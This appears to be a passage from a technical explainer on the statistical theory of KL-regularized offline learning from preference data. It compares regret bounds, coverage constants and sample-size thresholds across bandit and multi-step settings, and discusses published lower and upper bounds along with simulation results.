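Making the penalty ten times weaker raises the amount of data required a hundredfold. The RPO experiments seem to have used η = 100. At that value, their larger dataset of about 60,000 prompts would fall short of the threshold even in a problem as small as this one. With 1,000 prompts, 100 responses to each and C = 10, SAC is a million, and the threshold at η = 20 is 400 million labels. A reward model with shared features might lower the threshold, but the paper leaves that case for future work.

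The omitted factors are large. With the constants from the printed proof, and for one prompt, two responses and δ = 0.05, the two upper bounds cross at about 1,200 times the number of labels in the table.

The rate changes in the same way when a learner collects its own data. Ji and colleagues show that total regularized regret over T rounds is of order ηA · log²T when η is below √(T/A), and of order √(AT) when η is above it, up to further logarithms. At the boundary, the average regret per round is again about 1/η. These rates don't depend on C because the learner can try any response itself.

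### Why the rate changes at 1/η

A formula from Liu's lower-bound proof for problems with several steps shows the change in the simplest case. Suppose π_ref chooses evenly between two responses whose rewards differ by g, and the learner can't tell which is better. Its safest policy is to keep choosing evenly, which has a regularized regret of

(1/η) · log cosh(ηg/2).

This is about ηg²/8 when g is well below 1/η and close to g/2 when g is well above 1/η. The table uses η = 20, so 1/η = 0.05.

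| Undetected gap g | Labels needed to detect it, about 1/g² | Regret of choosing evenly | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.165 | |
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.066 | 2.5 times |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.022 | 3.1 times |
| 0.05 | 400 | 0.0060 | 3.6 times |
| 0.025 | 1,600 | 0.0015 | 3.9 times |

Each row uses four times as many labels as the one before, which would halve the regret at the slow 1/√n rate and quarter it at the fast 1/n rate. The actual reduction moves gradually from halving to quartering. The smallest gap the learner can detect shrinks at the same rate throughout, but the regret from missing a gap of that size starts to fall faster.

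### Many responses to estimate

The earlier lower bound of Zhao, Ji and colleagues is of order ηSC/n when rewards are unrelated, while their upper bound is of order ηS²A²C/n. The offline bandit paper closes this gap. Its version of KL-PCB bases the uncertainty bonus on how often each response appears in the data, which removes a factor of SA from the upper bound. The paper also constructs a new hard problem that adds a factor of A to the lower bound.

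In one example, there is a single prompt and π_ref is uniform over A responses. Up to half of the responses have a reward of either ½ + Δ or ½ − Δ, with the sign chosen separately for each, and the rest have a reward of ½. The soft optimum raises or lowers the probability of each response according to its sign. A learner that maximizes J_η therefore has to get all the signs right, and each wrong sign lowers J_η by about ηΔ²/A.

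Each response has about n/A labels, so the learner can't reliably detect a Δ of order √(A/n). It gets the sign wrong for a constant fraction of the responses, which gives a total regularized regret of order ηΔ², or ηA/n. For example, with 100 responses, 10,000 labels and noise of standard deviation 1, each estimated reward has an error of about 0.1. If half the responses have Δ = 0.1 and η = 2, a learner that returns π_ref has a regularized regret of about 0.005. Maximizing J_0 is easier, because the learner only needs to find one response with reward 0.6.

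The dependence on C comes from adding the common response from the earlier lower bound, which reduces the combined reference probability of these A responses to 1/C. With S prompts, each uncertain response then has about n/(SAC) labels, and the regret is of order ηSAC/n.

### Many responses tied for best

When regularization is weak, the usual hard problem has a single hidden response that is better than all the others. This problem gives a lower bound of order √(SC/n), which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √A. Adding more responses doesn't close this gap. As η grows, the soft optimum puts almost all its probability on the hidden response, so C approaches one over that response's probability under π_ref. If π_ref is uniform, adding responses makes the hidden one harder to find but raises C by the same proportion.

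Ties among the best responses avoid this problem because the soft optimum spreads over all of them. Suppose π_ref is uniform and k of the A responses are worse than the rest, which are tied. As η grows, C approaches A/(A − k) instead of A. If two thirds of the responses are worse, this limit is 3 for any A.

The problem is still hard to learn. Let the tied responses have reward ½ + Δ and the others ½ − Δ, with Δ of order √(A/n). The proof compares two versions of the problem in which one good response and one bad response swap rewards. The data look almost the same in both versions, so a learner that often picks a response when it is good must also pick it fairly often when it is bad.

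The proof then adds up all such trades. Each of the k bad responses can trade with any of the A − k good ones, so on average the learner must pick a bad response with probability at least of order k/A. Each such pick adds 2Δ to the regret, which is therefore at least of order k/√(An), up to a logarithmic factor. When k is two thirds of A, this bound is of order √(A/n), although C is only 3. Adding prompts and a common response, as before, raises the lower bound to √(SAC/n).

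The formula for a vanishing penalty and the best known rate without a penalty, √(SC/n), apply C to different comparators, so comparing them directly can exaggerate how much harder a vanishing penalty makes the problem. Suppose S = 1, there are 99 responses, 33 of them tied for best, and π_ref is uniform. In the limit, the soft optimum chooses evenly among the 33 and has C = 3, so its formula gives √(99 · 3/n) = √(297/n). A policy that always gives the same best response has C = 99, and the formula without a penalty gives √(99/n). These results differ by a factor of 1.7, whereas they would differ by √99 if C were the same in both formulas.

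The difference in coverage can be much larger when π_ref isn't uniform. If π_ref gives one of two tied responses with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.001, the soft optimum tends to give the first 99.8% of the time, with C near 2. A reward maximizer that always gives the second response has C = 1,000.

Ties also make plain reward maximization much easier when few responses are worse than the best. Suppose π_ref is uniform over A responses, k of which are worse than the best. The paper proves that, with n labels, picking the response with the highest average observed reward has an expected reward regret of at most order k/√(An), up to a logarithmic factor. With 100 responses and 10,000 labels, k/√(An) is 0.099 if 99 responses are worse than the best and 0.001 if only one is.

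### Limits of the matching bounds

The lower bounds don't cover every row of the threshold table. The fast-rate bound keeps the earlier lower bound's conditions on η and C, including η above about 2.8, so it doesn't apply at η = 2. The slow-rate bound requires n to lie between 10 · SAC · log A and η²SAC/(3456 · log A). Such an n exists only if η is at least about 186 · log A, which is 204 for three responses, so this bound doesn't apply at η = 20 or η = 100.

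The fast lower bound partly fills this gap. A learner can always discard labels, so a smaller dataset can't allow a better guarantee than a larger one. At the threshold, this lower bound is of order 1/η, and the same bound applies to every smaller dataset. The upper and lower bounds scale the same way with η, n and SAC, but the lower bound's constant in the printed proof is only about 0.0002, so the regret's actual size remains very uncertain.

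### When π_ref is already good enough

Strengthening the penalty lowers the threshold for the fast rate, but it also reduces the regret of a learner who ignores the data. The regularized regret of π_ref is

(1/η) · log E_π_ref[e^(ηr)] − E_π_ref[r]

for each prompt. Hoeffding's lemma states that if r lies between 0 and 1, the logarithm of the average of e^(η(r − mean)) is at most η²/8. Dividing by η shows that π_ref has a regularized regret of at most η/8. Liu proves the corresponding bound for several steps, ηH³/8, where H is the effective horizon.

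In the example with one good and one bad response at η = 2, the limit is 0.25 and the actual regret of π_ref is 0.212. At η = 0.08, the limit is 0.01, so a learner with a target regret of 0.01 needs no data.

When η is below √8, or about 2.8, the regret of π_ref, which is at most η/8, is already below 1/η, the level at which the fast rate begins. There is therefore no slow phase. In the first row of the threshold table, for example, the fast rate begins at a regret of 0.5, but the regret of π_ref is at most 0.25.

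Part of the apparent advantage of strong regularization is therefore a change of scale. Dividing the fast bound by π_ref's limit gives

(ηSAC/n) / (η/8) = 8 · SAC/n,

which doesn't depend on η. With SAC = 10, and again ignoring constants and logarithms, 8,000 labels reduce the bound to 1% of π_ref's limit. At η = 2 that is a regret of 0.0025, and at η = 0.02 it is 0.000025. The second number looks a hundred times better, but the learner has closed the same fraction of the gap.

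This rescaling removes the factor η from the bound, but it doesn't turn 1/n into 1/√n. In both hard problems, the gap that the learner can't detect is of order √(SAC/n), so regularization doesn't give the learner more information per label. It only reduces the suboptimality from missing a small gap, which is a real benefit when the goal is J_η.

### Several decision steps

When a language model writes a single answer, the result of each choice is known, because the new token is simply added to the text. In other problems, such as a conversation with a person, the learner must also estimate what happens next. Liu studies this case with K state–action pairs, rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, and effective horizon H. If the learner can request samples of any action in any state, the greedy estimator needs order

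KH³/(ε · max(ε, 1/η))

samples for a regularized regret of ε, plus a start-up cost of order KH. No algorithm can do better, up to logarithms, when ε is below a constant times min(H, ηH²). As with one step, the rate changes when the regret reaches about 1/η.

In simulations with H = 40 and four values of η, the greedy estimator's worst-case regret stayed within a factor of 3.6 of min(√(H³/N), ηH³/N) with 100 to 30 million samples per pair. At least on that small problem, the formula gives a good estimate of where the rate changes, even without fitted constants.

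The factor H³ comes from repeated visits. If a process returns to the same state about H times, one error in an estimated transition probability affects every visit. When Liu replaced the loops in the test problem with chains of distinct states, the leading constant in the regret grew roughly as H² instead of H³.

For a fixed dataset, coverage enters as well. Let C now be the largest ratio of the soft optimum's visits to a state–action pair to that pair's share of the data. In the paper on offline data, Liu proves a lower bound of order

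KCH³/(ε · max(ε, 1/η))

for C ≥ 4 and ε below a small constant times min(H, ηH²). The upper bounds match only part of it.

| Data | Condition on η | What the upper bounds achieve, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Any pair on request | Any η | Match, in the range of ε given above |
| Pairs drawn from a fixed distribution | η ≤ 0.71/H | Match |
| Pairs drawn from a fixed distribution | η > 0.71/H | An extra factor of H; a match for ε up to about 1/η if every relevant pair appears often enough |
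| Trajectories from π_ref | Any η | No general match |

The matching result in the second row requires strong regularization. At H = 20, η can be at most about 0.036, and the soft optimum never makes an action more than about twice as likely as π_ref does. Every ε in the lower bound's range is then below 1/η, so only the fast rate applies. For weaker regularization and ε above 1/η, the best upper bound contains a factor of H⁴, while the lower bound contains H³.

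The extra H comes from the uncertainty penalty. A simple penalty is set as if the value of the next state could vary by as much as H. Ignoring K and C, this allows for an error of H/√n at each step and H²/√n over a trajectory, which squares to H⁴/n. A variance-aware penalty uses the spread of the values in the data. The squares of these spreads add up to only about H² over a trajectory, which reduces the total error to H^1.5/√n and its square to H³/n.

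Liu tested both penalties with 1/η = 8H and a fixed number of samples. In theory, regret should grow as H³ under the simple penalty and as H² under the variance-aware one, and the fitted exponents were 3.06 and 2.16. The greedy estimator had lower regret than either penalized estimator, so this experiment doesn't show that pessimism is necessary. Liu leaves open whether it is necessary under strong regularization.

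*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* obtains a 1/ε sample size without pessimism for episodes of H steps, but its bound contains the factor e^(ηH(H+1)), which is about 60,000 when H = 10 and η = 0.1. The H⁷ bound described earlier, for the paper's pessimistic version, does not contain this factor.

Trajectories from π_ref add a difficulty, because the soft optimum's density ratio can be much larger over a whole trajectory than over one step. The ratio is at most e^η for one step and at most e^(ηH) for H steps with deterministic transitions. With random transitions, the e^(ηH) limit no longer holds, because each random outcome can lead to a new choice with up to H in reward at stake. On a long chain of such choices, the soft optimum takes the better action slightly more often than π_ref at every state, so the ratio of its chance of reaching the end to π_ref's grows exponentially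 with the length of the chain.

For η ≤ 1/H, Liu shows that this can multiply the number of samples needed by ηH²/ε raised to a power proportional to ηH. The effect is mild in practice, since the proven factor becomes large only when H/ε exceeds about 10⁷. For η ≤ 0.71/H, a pessimistic learner needs no coverage assumption, but its sample size grows as (1/ε)^(1 + 6ηH), a larger power than in the lower bound.

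The constants are even less certain here than in the one-step case. For K = 101, C = 4, H = 20, η = 0.035 and ε = 0.01, the upper and lower bounds match on a fixed distribution of pairs. The formula without constants gives about 11 million samples for these values, while the lower bound as printed requires only about 100. The upper bounds are too large at the sample sizes in Liu's simulations, where they exceed the regret of returning π_ref.
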